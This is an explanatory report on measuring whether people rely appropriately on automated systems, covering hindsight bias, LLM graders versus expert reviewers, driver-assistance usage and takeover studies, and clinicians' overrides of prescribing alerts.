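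Acting on a prediction can also make it look right. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that gives a patient a 9% chance of survival, in a hospital that offers a form of life support only to patients with at least a 10% chance. The patient doesn't receive it and dies. The prediction and the decision to follow it both look right, even if the treatment would have saved the patient. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can remain accurate after a hospital adopts it and still do harm, and that a loss of accuracy can be a sign that it is helping.

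For warnings and prognoses, a reviewer should ask whether the patient's condition at the time justified the recommendation. Statisticians can try to estimate what would have happened without treatment, but they have to assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. A trial that randomly assigns some wards to use the model avoids that assumption, but it measures whether patients benefit, not whether each warning was correct.

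### Hindsight and what the user could have known

The reviewers used everything they now know to judge that the AI was wrong in 12 of the cases where staff accepted its output, but whether staff relied on it appropriately depends on what they could have known at the time.

People find it hard to ignore an outcome once they know it. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* reports an experiment in which 62 doctors who supervise trainees in general practice scored trainees' diagnostic decisions in six ambiguous cases. Each case had two versions, which differed only in a final sentence giving a good or a bad outcome. The average score was 6.26 out of 10 when the outcome was good and 5.25 when it was bad. A score of 5 or below meant insufficient performance.

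Reviewers can limit this problem by working in two stages. They first see only what the user could see, and decide whether a competent person should have followed the recommendation. After recording that answer, they see the test results or later events and decide whether the recommendation was right.

They also need to agree on what a user should have known about the AI. Fok and Weld list several kinds of information that could guide the user's choice. Users may know only the AI's past accuracy, or they may know where it tends to fail, as an experienced photographer knows that automatic exposure is unreliable in snow. They may also know that one kind of answer is more reliable than another. For example, if an AI almost never raises a false alarm, it makes sense to accept its positive findings and examine its negative ones. Staff can hardly be blamed for missing errors caused by a known weakness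 in the tool if the manager never told them about it.

Suppose the reviewers decide that a competent person could have spotted 5 of the 12 missed errors. That implies about 119 avoidable misses in the whole log. If the 400 errors staff caught were all detectable too, staff caught about 77% of the detectable errors. This figure measures their reliance more fairly than the 58%, which better measures how much protection their review gives. Both estimates are imprecise, and the 77% depends on only five cases.

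### How far model graders can replace experts

On narrow questions with explicit criteria, model graders can agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* compared a grader with physicians who assessed an AI's answers to patients' questions about surgery. The grader and the physicians agreed on 93.1% of answers, with a kappa of 0.85. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* assessed answers to questions about eye problems. On accuracy, a grader and a senior ophthalmologist had a kappa of 0.79, higher than the 0.66 between that ophthalmologist and a junior doctor. On completeness, the two doctors agreed more (0.57) than the grader and the senior ophthalmologist did (0.44).

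Graders seem to have particular trouble noticing omissions. Abou Mrad and colleagues report a test in which eight grader designs could barely tell a complete clinical note from the same note with a fact removed. Performance partly recovered when the grader checked each fact in the conversation against the note. The grader's instructions also matter a great deal. In an audit of AI note-taking tools, the grader confirmed 9.3% of suspected errors under one set of instructions and 79.0% when only the instructions were changed.

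High agreement can hide these failures. If 5 of 100 notes are unsafe, a grader that passes every note agrees with the experts 95% of the time. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on German hospital documents. They detected between 13% and 90% of harmful errors, depending on the model and its instructions. The version that detected 90% had the lowest overall agreement with experts, so a hospital that chose its grader by agreement would have rejected it. All six models can run on a hospital's own computers, and stronger models may do better.

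All six models also favoured summaries written by AI over those written by people. When a clinician rejects the AI's text and writes her own, a grader with this bias will tend to rate the AI's version higher and count a justified override as a mistake. However, *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* found no sign of this bias in a comparison of 37 patients' diagnoses, although the grader and the physician disagreed too rarely for the test to be very informative.

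An evaluator can correct for a grader's mistakes if experts have measured them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard formula from medical screening. Here, sensitivity is the share of wrong recommendations that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of right ones that it passes:

true error rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

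Suppose the manager uses a grader with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity to check all 9,500 acceptances, and it flags 689 of them (7.25%). Most of these are false alarms, and the formula corrects for them to give the true figure of 3%, or 285 missed errors. But the result depends heavily on the specificity. At 97% specificity, the same number of flags would imply 524 missed errors, and at 93%, only 33. To measure the specificity to within two percentage points, experts would have to check about 450 correct recommendations, more than the 400 reviews the grader was supposed to replace.

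Lee and colleagues also derive a condition for when a corrected grader gives a more precise estimate than having experts review the same number of cases directly. If the AI is wrong in 3% of cases, a grader that is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers would have to be about 97% accurate to meet the condition. None of the seven graders they tested met it on a benchmark of people's preferences between chatbot answers, though the stronger ones came closer. On an easier benchmark, even a small model met it.

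A grader can be more useful for deciding which cases experts should review. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes having a model grade every case and experts review a random sample, with a known chance of selection for each case. The experts' verdicts then correct the model's, so the estimate stays valid even if the model grades poorly. In one example, where the model's ratings explain 70% of the variation in the experts' ratings, 65 expert reviews and 2,000 model grades give an estimate as precise as 200 expert reviews alone.

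The saving is smaller when errors are rare. The manager's grader would explain only about 24% of the variation, so with a simple random sample it could save her at most about a quarter of the expert reviews. She would do better to sample flagged cases more heavily. If experts reviewed 100 of the 689 flagged acceptances and 300 of the other 8,811, the estimate of missed errors would be about as precise as one from 950 random reviews. Experts would still have to review some unflagged cases because the grader overlooked about 57 errors among them. On average, experts would find only about two of those errors in 300 reviews, so the estimate would still depend on very few cases.

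## Driver assistance: when drivers switch it on and when they take over

Driver assistance adjusts a car's steering and speed continuously, so there are no separate recommendations for an evaluator to sample, and nobody judges whether each adjustment was right. The usage record mostly shows when the driver switched the system on and when it stopped. But researchers have put cameras in many of these cars, so they can compare the record with what the driver was doing at the time.

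### What the systems do and what they record

Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows for traffic ahead. Lane centring steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. A car that does both has partial automation, also called Level 2, and its driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over. Many of these systems require hands on the wheel. Hands-free ones, such as General Motors' Super Cruise, work only on approved highways and monitor the driver's eyes instead. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also handles turns, traffic lights and roundabouts in cities, but the driver still has to supervise it.

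A complete log would show when the system was available, when the driver activated it, how far it drove and how each engagement ended. The endings are hard to interpret because drivers sometimes take over when the system hasn't made a mistake. The system may also hand back control, either because it can't handle the road or because the driver has stopped responding. If the driver has stopped responding, the disengagement is evidence about the driver rather than the limits of the automation. In 2020 Teslas, for example, drivers who ignored a series of reminders lost access to Autopilot, Tesla's older highway system, for the rest of the trip.

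Some records don't show who ended an engagement. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), a trial of Volvo's Pilot Assist, excluded the 0.7% of driving time when the system was on but inactive, partly because either the driver or the car could have caused the interruption. Researchers usually have to ask drivers why an engagement ended, as *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) did with Tesla users.

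### Share of which miles?

The opt-in rate for driver assistance is usually a share of miles, so the same behaviour can produce very different rates depending on which cars and miles are counted. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) cites data from owners of cars with Super Cruise. Those who used the system had it on for an average of 40% of their miles on roads where it was available. But 28% of the cars never used it, and including them lowers the average to about 29%. If a quarter of all driving took place on eligible roads, Super Cruise would account for about 7% of total miles.

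Use also varied widely around the average. Among cars whose drivers used Super Cruise at all, nearly half had it on for less than 10% of eligible miles. In an earlier Volvo trial that Cicchino describes, drivers used Pilot Assist for between 0.2% and 65% of their miles on limited-access roads, which are motorways and similar roads without junctions.

Tesla's figures show an even larger gap. Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission to European regulators, lists about 1.9 billion FSD miles in North America for the first ten months of 2025. That is 7% of all the miles in its table, which includes manual driving in cars whose owners don't have FSD. In a separate count limited to cars whose owners had enabled FSD, it made 61% of lane changes on highways and 35% on other roads. These shares may differ from FSD's share of miles, because FSD may change lanes more or less often than a person would, but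 they come much closer to measuring how often people choose FSD when they can.

Even the share of available miles doesn't show whether people use the system mostly on the roads where it works well.

### Timely takeovers in the MIT Autopilot study

*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT, is the best-known attempt to judge reliance from takeovers. They recorded owners of Tesla's Model S and Model X, who used Autopilot for 34.8% of their miles. They then reviewed 18,928 disengagements for "tricky situations", in which the driver had to anticipate or respond to a problem.

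The researchers found that about 8,700 disengagements, fewer than half, involved a tricky situation, so counting takeovers would have been a poor way to count the system's errors. The recordings covered 323,384 miles, according to *MIT Study*, a summary by Rei on the technology site Slashdot. Drivers acted before the problem developed in 90.6% of tricky situations and responded quickly in another 4.5%. The remaining 4.9% were classed as "other", and the researchers found no slow responses or missed problems. They concluded that these drivers maintained "functional vigilance", meaning they stayed attentive enough to supervise the car.

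This was better evidence than a takeover rate, because people looked at what was happening on the road. But the researchers reviewed only disengagements, so they would have missed a driver who was looking at a phone while Autopilot drifted towards the next lane and then corrected itself. The study can show that drivers who took over usually did so in good time, but not how often drivers should have taken over and didn't.

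The motoring site The Drive objected more broadly in *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users Comes With Massive Caveats* that the study neglected human factors and fell well short of showing that safety concerns about Autopilot were unfounded.

Later work from the same data collection was less reassuring. Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, reported that MIT researchers had found a noticeable drop in attention when Autopilot was on. According to InsideEVs, another news site, the researchers modelled where drivers looked around the time of 290 driver-initiated disengagements. Drivers looked away from the road more with Autopilot on, and made fewer glances related to driving. The earlier and later findings can both be true, because a driver may look up in time for a difficult junction they know about and still be slow to notice something unexpected.

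### Steady use and growing inattention

A driver's first weeks with a system should show whether use changes with experience. Researchers around Salt Lake City lent each of 30 commuters one of five vehicle models with partial automation for six to eight weeks. None had used such a system before. The researchers encouraged them to use it on interstates as often as they felt comfortable, but told them not to on one randomly chosen day each week.

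On days when the commuters could choose whether to use the automation, they used it for 77% of the recorded time, though individual shares ranged from 25% to 99%. The share didn't change significantly over the weeks, and neither did the time they took to switch the system back on after a disengagement. Going by usage alone, they seemed to have settled into a routine almost immediately.

Yet among drivers who received warnings from the system, the warnings became more frequent. Most of the cars warned drivers who hadn't applied enough force to the steering wheel, and the Cadillac warned drivers who looked away from the road. Drivers therefore seem to have changed how they supervised the system without changing how much they used it.

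These commuters did show some sensible selectivity, using automation less in heavy traffic, bad weather, roadworks and other difficult conditions. That is closer to evidence of appropriate reliance than total mileage is, although the researchers didn't measure how well the systems handled each condition. Slow traffic was the most common difficulty, and some systems may handle it well.

Drivers did more secondary tasks, such as texting, with automation on than when they had chosen to drive manually. But on days when they weren't allowed to use automation, they did about as many as with it on. Part of the difference may therefore have come from when drivers chose to use automation, so comparing only automated driving with voluntary manual driving could overstate automation's effect. Smartphone use also rose week by week whether or not automation was on.

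Reagan and colleagues, from MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit research group, looked for similar changes with Volvo's Pilot Assist. They lent two cars to 29 drivers for four weeks each. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups: A drove before the updates, B between them and C after both. Analysts checked the video for distracting tasks that needed the hands and eyes, such as using a phone, eating or adjusting the car's controls. The figures below cover limited-access roads, and the usage shares are calculated from the hours the researchers report.

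| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of driving time with Pilot Assist on** | | | |
| Weeks 1–2 | 8% | 13% | 44% |
| Weeks 3–4 | 6% | 6% | 24% |
| **Time on distracting tasks, Pilot Assist on** | | | |
| Weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| **Time on distracting tasks, driving manually** | | | |
| Weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |

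In groups A and B, drivers used Pilot Assist less in the second fortnight but were about three times as distracted when they did use it. Someone with only the usage log might have concluded that these drivers were becoming more cautious. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start.

The evidence for change over time is weaker than it appears from the percentages. Group B drove for only about 36 minutes with Pilot Assist in the second fortnight, and group A for about an hour. The increase in distracting tasks was statistically significant in group B but not in group A, although group A did spend significantly more time with both hands off the wheel (6.2%, up from 0.5%). Group C provided far more data, but its drivers had different software, drove about twice as much as either other group, and received training that emphasised the system's benefits, while the training for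 groups A and B emphasised its limits. The study can't separate the effects of these differences.

### Learning when the reminders come

Drivers can learn to work around reminders meant to keep them attentive. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people through their first month with Autopilot in a 2020 Tesla Model 3. The car used turning force on the wheel as a sign that the driver was holding it. If it detected none, it showed a silent visual reminder, then added sounds, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot.

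Over 12,161 miles on Autopilot, the drivers received 3,858 reminders, or about one every three miles. The two kinds of reminder changed in opposite directions:

| Estimated reminders per 1,000 Autopilot miles | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ended at the silent stage | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated further | 4.2 | 1.5 |

The video suggests that drivers learned how long they could look away, although they would have appeared more attentive in a log of escalated reminders. Around the silent reminders, the share of time they spent looking off the road was nine percentage points higher in week 4, as was the share they spent doing things unrelated to driving. They also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after the reminder stopped.

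Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers moved from long periods of inattention to shorter, more frequent ones. That may still be an improvement, since longer glances away are more dangerous. The researchers analysed video only from around the reminders, so they couldn't measure inattention over whole trips. The drivers were also getting used to an unfamiliar car, and the study had no comparison group without Autopilot.

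A reminder also didn't always mean that the driver was inattentive. In about half of the silent cases, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers usually cleared a reminder by nudging the wheel, sometimes with a knee, or by turning a dial on it. The car would have logged each of these as a satisfactory response.

Only four drivers triggered the most severe safeguard, a lockout. One of them accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so a group average would have hidden the driver whose reliance was most worrying.

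### Why few takeovers can mean two different things

A driver who trusts a system for good reasons will use it regularly and seldom take over, but so will a driver who has stopped watching, at least until the system makes a mistake that matters.

As a driver-assistance system gets safer, its takeover record becomes weaker evidence of whether the driver is watching. Suppose a system needs the driver to take over once every 5,000 miles on average, and a commuter uses it for 1,000 miles a month. No takeover will be needed in about 82% of months, and in those months an attentive driver and an inattentive one could have identical logs. If the system improves so that it needs a takeover only once every 50,000 miles, the figure rises to 98%.

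Takeovers for other reasons don't solve this problem. A driver who always takes over at the same exit may not be paying attention between takeovers. Eye-tracking data is more informative, but a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else.

### Fewer crashes where the system was seldom on

Crash records might show whether drivers and a system perform well together, even if logs can't show whether drivers supervise the system properly. Cicchino, of IIHS, compared police-reported crashes in 17 US states for model-year 2017 to 2019 Nissan Rogues. Some of the cars had ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation, and others had only crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking.

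On limited-access roads, where drivers mostly use partial automation, Rogues with ProPILOT had 26% fewer rear-end crashes per mile than Rogues with automatic emergency braking alone. The reduction was larger, at 43%, on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom have ProPILOT on. Crashes in which a car left its lane showed a similar pattern, with reductions of 25% and 31%, although ProPILOT's lane centring doesn't work below about 37 mph unless the car is following another vehicle. The lower crash rates on limited-access roads may therefore not be a benefit of the system.

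Something else about these cars or their owners therefore probably explains much of the difference. Better headlights may be one reason, because the reduction in lane-departure crashes was larger in the dark. IIHS (2024) reports that Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have better headlights. Headlights are a less convincing explanation for the difference in rear-end crashes, since the car in front has its own lights. People who paid for ProPILOT may also have driven more carefully.

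Cicchino's analysis doesn't rule out a benefit. She knew each group's total mileage but not how much of it was on each type of road. If ProPILOT owners drove more on motorways and less in town, they would have fewer low-speed crashes for that reason alone, and the calculation would understate any benefit on motorways. She also didn't know whether the system was on when a crash happened. In BMWs, she found no significant difference in lane-departure crashes between cars with partial automation and cars with only lane departure prevention, which steers a car back when it drifts out of its lane.

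Even so, the low-speed comparison is a useful check that any evaluator can copy. If people who use a system also do better where they don't use it, their better results can't all be due to the system.

### Features that drivers switch off

Drivers may also reject a safety feature altogether. Cicchino cites earlier IIHS research in which only about half of drivers kept lane departure prevention on, even in cars that remembered the setting from the previous trip. She expected even lower use in the Rogue, where drivers had to turn it on again for every trip. A low rate of use in the Rogue would therefore partly reflect the effort of turning the feature on each time.

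IIHS also reports that most drivers who use crash-avoidance features leave them on all the time. This is compatible with the lower figure if people who have switched a feature off no longer count as users, but the two statements give very different impressions of how well drivers accept these features.

Whether switching off a driver assistance feature is underreliance depends on how much benefit the driver loses. US studies link automatic emergency braking to about 50% fewer rear-end crashes, but lane departure warning and prevention to only 7% to 12% fewer crashes of the relevant kinds. The lane departure figures are averages over all equipped cars, including those with the feature switched off. If only half the cars had it on, the reduction for those cars could be roughly twice as large, assuming the drivers were otherwise alike. An evaluator would also need to know how often the feature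 intervened unnecessarily.

### What Tesla infers from its latest figures

Tesla has published the most recent large-scale figures on supervised driving. Teslarati (2026), a site that covers the company, reports that owners drove 2.25 billion miles with Full Self-Driving (FSD) in 2024, 4.25 billion in 2025 and 1 billion in the first 50 days of 2026. It attributes the growth partly to a larger fleet and free trials. Total mileage can therefore rise quickly even if no individual driver relies on the system more.

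Tesla draws a stronger conclusion in *Article 39*. It states that drivers have been disengaging FSD less often while mileage has risen and collision rates have fallen. It infers that FSD is becoming safer and more reliable, and that drivers are more comfortable using it. Tesla cites its Study 4 for the disengagement figures, but that study is about driver fatigue.

A falling disengagement rate adds little to this argument, because it would also fall if drivers paid less attention. The collision rate is better evidence, since inattention should raise it. Between 2024 and 2025, major collisions per mile with FSD fell by 43% on urban collector roads, which link local streets to main roads. The falls on other non-highway roads were about as large but not statistically significant, because there were few collisions to compare. On highways the rate rose by 17%, which wasn't significant either.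 However, the collision rate measures the car and driver together, so better software could hide worse supervision.

Tesla also compares FSD with manual driving. According to Teslarati, Tesla reports one major collision every 5.3 million miles with FSD, and one every 2.2 million miles when people drive Teslas manually with active safety features, such as emergency braking. On its website, Tesla calls the improvement "clear and undeniable".

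Part of this gap comes from where people use FSD. In the 2025 data in *Article 39*, highways have the lowest collision rates of the four types of road, and they account for 63% of FSD miles but only 46% of manual miles. Overall, manual driving had about 2.5 times as many major collisions per mile as FSD. If the manual miles had been spread across the road types in the same way as the FSD miles, the ratio would still have been about 2.0. But drivers also choose when to use FSD on a given road. Tesla acknowledges in the submission that it couldn't account for traffic, weather or time of day, and that its comparisons aren't causal estimates. The Utah commuters used automation less in difficult conditions, and if Tesla owners do the same, that would make FSD look safer.

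Tesla's evidence on attention has similar weaknesses. Only 2.5% of FSD lane changes in North America followed a driver-monitoring warning within seven seconds, which Tesla takes as a sign of high attentiveness. The figure shows that few drivers crossed the threshold for a warning, but drivers can learn where such a threshold lies, as the Autopilot drivers did. However, FSD also monitors drivers with a camera, which is probably harder to satisfy than a steering-wheel sensor.

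On highways, Tesla's monitoring detected 67% fewer signs of fatigue per mile with FSD than in manual driving. The Utah researchers found more signs of fatigue with automation than in manual driving that people had chosen, but no difference between automation and manual driving on days when automation was forbidden. Tesla's comparison includes no days when FSD was forbidden, so it can't show whether FSD keeps people alert or whether alert people are more likely to switch it on.

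### Why takeovers in test fleets measure something else

Companies also count takeovers when their own staff test a system. Before it could offer FSD to customers in Europe, Tesla had employees drive more than 793,000 miles with it in eight European countries. Tesla trains these operators to use the system with as little human input as possible, and argues that the results therefore show how the software itself performs. This is a reasonable way to test software, but the operators' takeovers depend on their instructions and training, so a low count isn't evidence that ordinary drivers would rely on FSD appropriately.

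Tesla studied where drivers looked during 28,307 lane changes in Europe. Before a lane change to the right, 92% of operators using FSD made at least one relevant check, compared with 81% of those driving manually. Tesla calls this strong evidence against overreliance. But the operators were trained staff, and a glance at the car's screen counted as a relevant check. Tesla reports consistent results from demonstration drives with people who weren't trained safety drivers, but these participants are also unlikely to behave like owners on a daily commute.

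Instructions to test drivers can change the number of takeovers even when the software is identical. Suppose two companies test the same system, which gets into ten awkward situations in every 10,000 miles, one of which would end in a crash if nobody stepped in. A company that tells its drivers to take over whenever they have doubts may record ten takeovers, while one that tells them to wait until a crash seems likely may record one. The second company's system would look ten times better because its drivers accepted more risk.

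Reporting rules also affect which disengagements are counted. California has long required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements caused by technical failures or safety concerns, but not every routine return to manual driving. A customer's log would normally include both. To find out whether a test driver's takeover was necessary, engineers have to work out what the car would have done next, for example by replaying the situation in a simulator.

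## Clinical decision support: when clinicians override alerts

Unlike driver assistance, a prescribing alert is a single recommendation about one patient, so reviewers can judge from the patient's record whether the doctor should have followed it. Researchers have been doing this since about 2000. Most of their studies concern alerts based on fixed rules rather than machine learning. But these studies are the longest record of research on overrides, and the few field studies of alerts from language models run into the same problems.

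When a doctor orders a drug, the hospital's software compares the order with the patient's allergies, other drugs, age and kidney function. If the order matches one of the software's rules, the doctor sees an alert. An interruptive alert blocks the order until the doctor responds, while a passive alert appears beside the order and needs no response. Overriding an alert means going ahead with the order anyway. Some hospitals make this harder. At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, a doctor who wants to override a serious alert has to contact a pharmacist for a password that changes every day.

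### First response and final response

A doctor's first response to an alert doesn't always determine what the patient receives. Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022), in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, studied two years of alerts about very severe drug interactions at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium. Doctors overrode 88.2% of the 38,409 alerts. The paper calls the remaining 11.8% the "initial" acceptance rate because pharmacists later reviewed doctors' reasons for overriding. The pharmacists reviewed 14,320 overrides and sent the doctor a recommendation in 453 cases (3.2%). Doctors accepted 79.2% of these recommendations, so about 360 alerts logged as overridden eventually led to a change.

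Some Leuven doctors also said they overrode alerts because they had already stopped one of the two drugs. The log recorded these responses as overrides, even though the doctors had done what the alerts were meant to prompt.

Acceptances can be just as misleading. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima et al., 2015) reports 1,449 logged alerts about contraindicated drug pairs in one year at Hokkaido. Many were repeats. Some doctors clicked "cancel" to dismiss the alert, discovered they had cancelled the order, and entered it again with a password. Others cancelled on purpose, thought it over and then ordered the same drugs. Merging repeated alerts for the same doctor, patient and drug pair left only 170, of which doctors had overridden 65.3%.

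Counting reorders as overrides can change an override rate a great deal. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, studied passive alerts in an emergency department in Seoul. They sampled 200 alerts logged as overridden and 182 logged as accepted, then reclassified an acceptance as an override if the same patient got the identical prescription within 48 hours. At most 27 of the 182 acceptances remained, and the override rate in the sample rose from 52% to 92.9%. An evaluator should therefore report what the doctor clicked and, separately, whether the order still stood a day or two later.

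### Similar override rates, opposite verdicts

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies. Doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts, and reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. Knowing how often doctors overrode a type of alert is little help in guessing how often they were right to. The review's tables include these examples, where both outpatient rows come from one study and both intensive-care rows from another:

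| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Outpatients, allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Outpatients, kidney function | 78% | 12% |
| Intensive care, kidney function | 97% | 88% |
| Intensive care, dose | 97% | 44% |

Doctors overrode about 77 of every 100 outpatient allergy alerts, and about 6 of those overrides were wrong. They overrode 78 of every 100 outpatient kidney alerts, and about 69 of those overrides were wrong.

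The review seems to contain an even starker example, but it may be a mistake. Two of its studies cover the same network of practices around Boston from 2009 to 2011, and both found that prescribers overrode about 60% of drug-interaction alerts. The review lists 68% of these overrides as appropriate in one study and 12% in the other. However, the National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, a short summary of the study with the lower figure, gives 12% as the result for kidney alerts and as the bottom of the range. The review lists 12% for both kidney and drug-interaction alerts, so the drug-interaction figure may be a copying error.

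If that is an error, it isn't the review's only one. One of its tables lists the override rate as 53.4% for the 68% study. In the original paper, 53.4% is the share of sampled overrides that involved the ten most common pairings of drug classes.

The 68% also needs some care because it comes from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, not from a sample of ordinary prescribers. For *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), Slight, Seger and colleagues picked eight overrides at random from each of the 62. A physician and a pharmacist classed an override as inappropriate if the drug combination put the patient at risk of serious harm, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. By this test, 338 of the 496 overrides were appropriate.

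A pharmacist then read the patients' charts to check whether prescribers had done what they said they would when they overrode the alert. They had in 214 of the 338 cases. In 121 of the 338, the prescriber had said they would monitor the patient, but the charts showed monitoring in only 43 of those. If an override counts as appropriate only when the prescriber also followed through, the share of appropriate overrides drops from 68% to 43%.

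Kidney alerts offer a sounder comparison, because two studies of the Boston network judged the same type of alert in the same years. In both, prescribers overrode 78% of kidney alerts. The broad outpatient study found 12% of the overrides appropriate, while *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) found 29.4% appropriate. Two thirds of the 2014 paper's sample came from the heaviest overriders. Most of the overrides it judged appropriate were for patients whose kidney function had dipped only temporarily or was close to the alert's threshold.

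Cho's reviewers agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.93, and several other studies in the review report similar agreement. High agreement means that a team applied its own criteria consistently, but another team might have written different criteria, so the verdicts are less solid than they look.

### Judging prescribers by how often they override

Cho and colleagues also checked whether prescribers who override often have worse judgement. Among prescribers with more than 20 kidney alerts, the 25 heaviest overriders rejected 95.0% of them and the rest rejected 78.9%. Reviewers found 28.4% of the heavy overriders' decisions appropriate, compared with 31.6% of the others'. A manager looking for careless prescribers would therefore have learned very little from override rates about how well prescribers chose which alerts to reject.

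If the sample is representative, the heavy overriders made about 68 inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts, compared with about 54 for the others. This was mostly because they overrode more alerts overall, and the lighter overriders still made too many inappropriate overrides to serve as a model.

Whether reviewers accepted an override depended more on the type of prescription than on who wrote it. They accepted 36% of overrides when the doctor or nurse was renewing a drug, but only 5% when the drug was new. Clinicians usually said they overrode the alert because the patient had tolerated the drug before, which is more believable for a renewal.

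### Reviewing the accepted alerts as well

Most override studies cover only overridden alerts, but Park and colleagues also reviewed accepted ones. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judged whether each of the 382 alerts was clinically relevant to the patient and whether the doctor had responded appropriately. Only 28 alerts (7.3%) were relevant.

| | Doctor followed the alert | Doctor overrode the alert |
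|---|---|---|
| **Alert was relevant** | 13 | 15 |
| **Alert was irrelevant** | 8 | 340 |

For another six irrelevant alerts, the reviewers couldn't decide whether the response was appropriate.

The doctors responded appropriately in 92.4% of cases, but a doctor who overrode every alert without reading it would have done so in 92.7%. When an alert was relevant, the doctors overrode it more than half the time.

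The original log did not help identify the relevant alerts. Of the alerts it recorded as overridden, 7.0% were relevant, compared with 7.7% of those it recorded as accepted. Both figures are low partly because Park and colleagues excluded drug interactions and chose 20 alerts that doctors often overrode. The reviewers agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.47 on relevance and 0.28 on the doctors' responses.

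### Alert fatigue

People who see many irrelevant alerts tend to start dismissing alerts in general, including important ones. This is called alert fatigue. Alert fatigue is hard to distinguish from good judgement in a usage log, because a doctor who correctly rejects many false alarms and a doctor who has stopped reading alerts both have a high override rate.

One clue to whether clinicians rely on alerts appropriately is whether the override rate changes when it should. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) examined 101,492 allergy alerts from 2023 at a large hospital in Alabama. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Many of the alerts were probably unnecessary, since only 9.7% concerned the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, and in 70% of cases the patient had received the drug before.

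But prescribers overrode almost all the other alerts too. They rejected 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. They rejected 98.9% when the hospital's records showed that the patient had already received the drug, and 98.8% when they didn't. If prescribers had been checking whether the patient had tolerated the drug, the override rate should have been lower for patients with no record of taking it. This suggests habit but doesn't prove it, because some of those patients may have taken the drug elsewhere and most of their alerts may have been false too. Doctors at the hospital also told the researchers informally that they often see these alerts coming and pick a meaningless reason to get past them.

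The reasons doctors log for overriding alerts are weak evidence of what they were thinking. The most common reason in Alabama was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", at 42.8%. Slight's chart review gives some indication of how often doctors take the precautions they promise.

At Leuven, the high override rate seems to have been mostly justified. Half of the alerts warned about combining two blood thinners, usually because the software checked for interacting drugs up to a week either side of a prescription. A doctor who switched a patient from one blood thinner to another would get an alert even if the patient never took both. Doctors overrode 92% of these alerts. Pharmacists reviewed 8,159 of the overrides and found only 88 in which the patient was on both drugs. Doctors accepted the pharmacists' advice in all 88 cases.

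So doctors were right about 99% of the time, but the 88 exceptions were the mistakes the alert was meant to prevent. In a survey, 56 doctors named this alert as the least useful kind and 53 named it as the most useful, though only about one in ten of those invited replied.

### Overrides and harm to patients

Poly and colleagues list three studies from intensive care units that looked for adverse drug events (injuries caused by medicines). All three linked inappropriate overrides to more of these events. Masud and colleagues cite earlier research in which inappropriate overrides raised the risk sixfold.

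These are associations, and they may have other explanations. The patients whose doctors take the biggest risks with drugs may be the sickest. Reviewers who see in the chart that a patient came to harm may be more likely to call the override inappropriate, as with the trainees' decisions in the hindsight experiment.

Other studies have found no harm, but they can miss rare events. Nasuhara and colleagues found no incidents among the 111 overrides at Hokkaido, in records covering up to 28 months after the prescriptions. With so few cases, the true incident rate could still be nearly 3%.

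### An AI adviser that clinicians had to ask for

The most detailed field evidence on alerts from a language model comes from Penda Health, a private network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training followed by a supervised internship. In February 2024 Penda gave these officers AI Consult, a tool based on an OpenAI model. When a clinician clicked a button, the model commented on the notes for that visit.

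This first version was optional, so its opt-in rate is some evidence of what clinicians wanted. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Clinicians rated 31% of the responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. In interviews, they described using the tool for difficult or unclear cases and skipping it for familiar ones. This is a sensible use of their time if they can tell which cases are difficult, but the researchers warned that overconfident clinicians would ask for advice too rarely.

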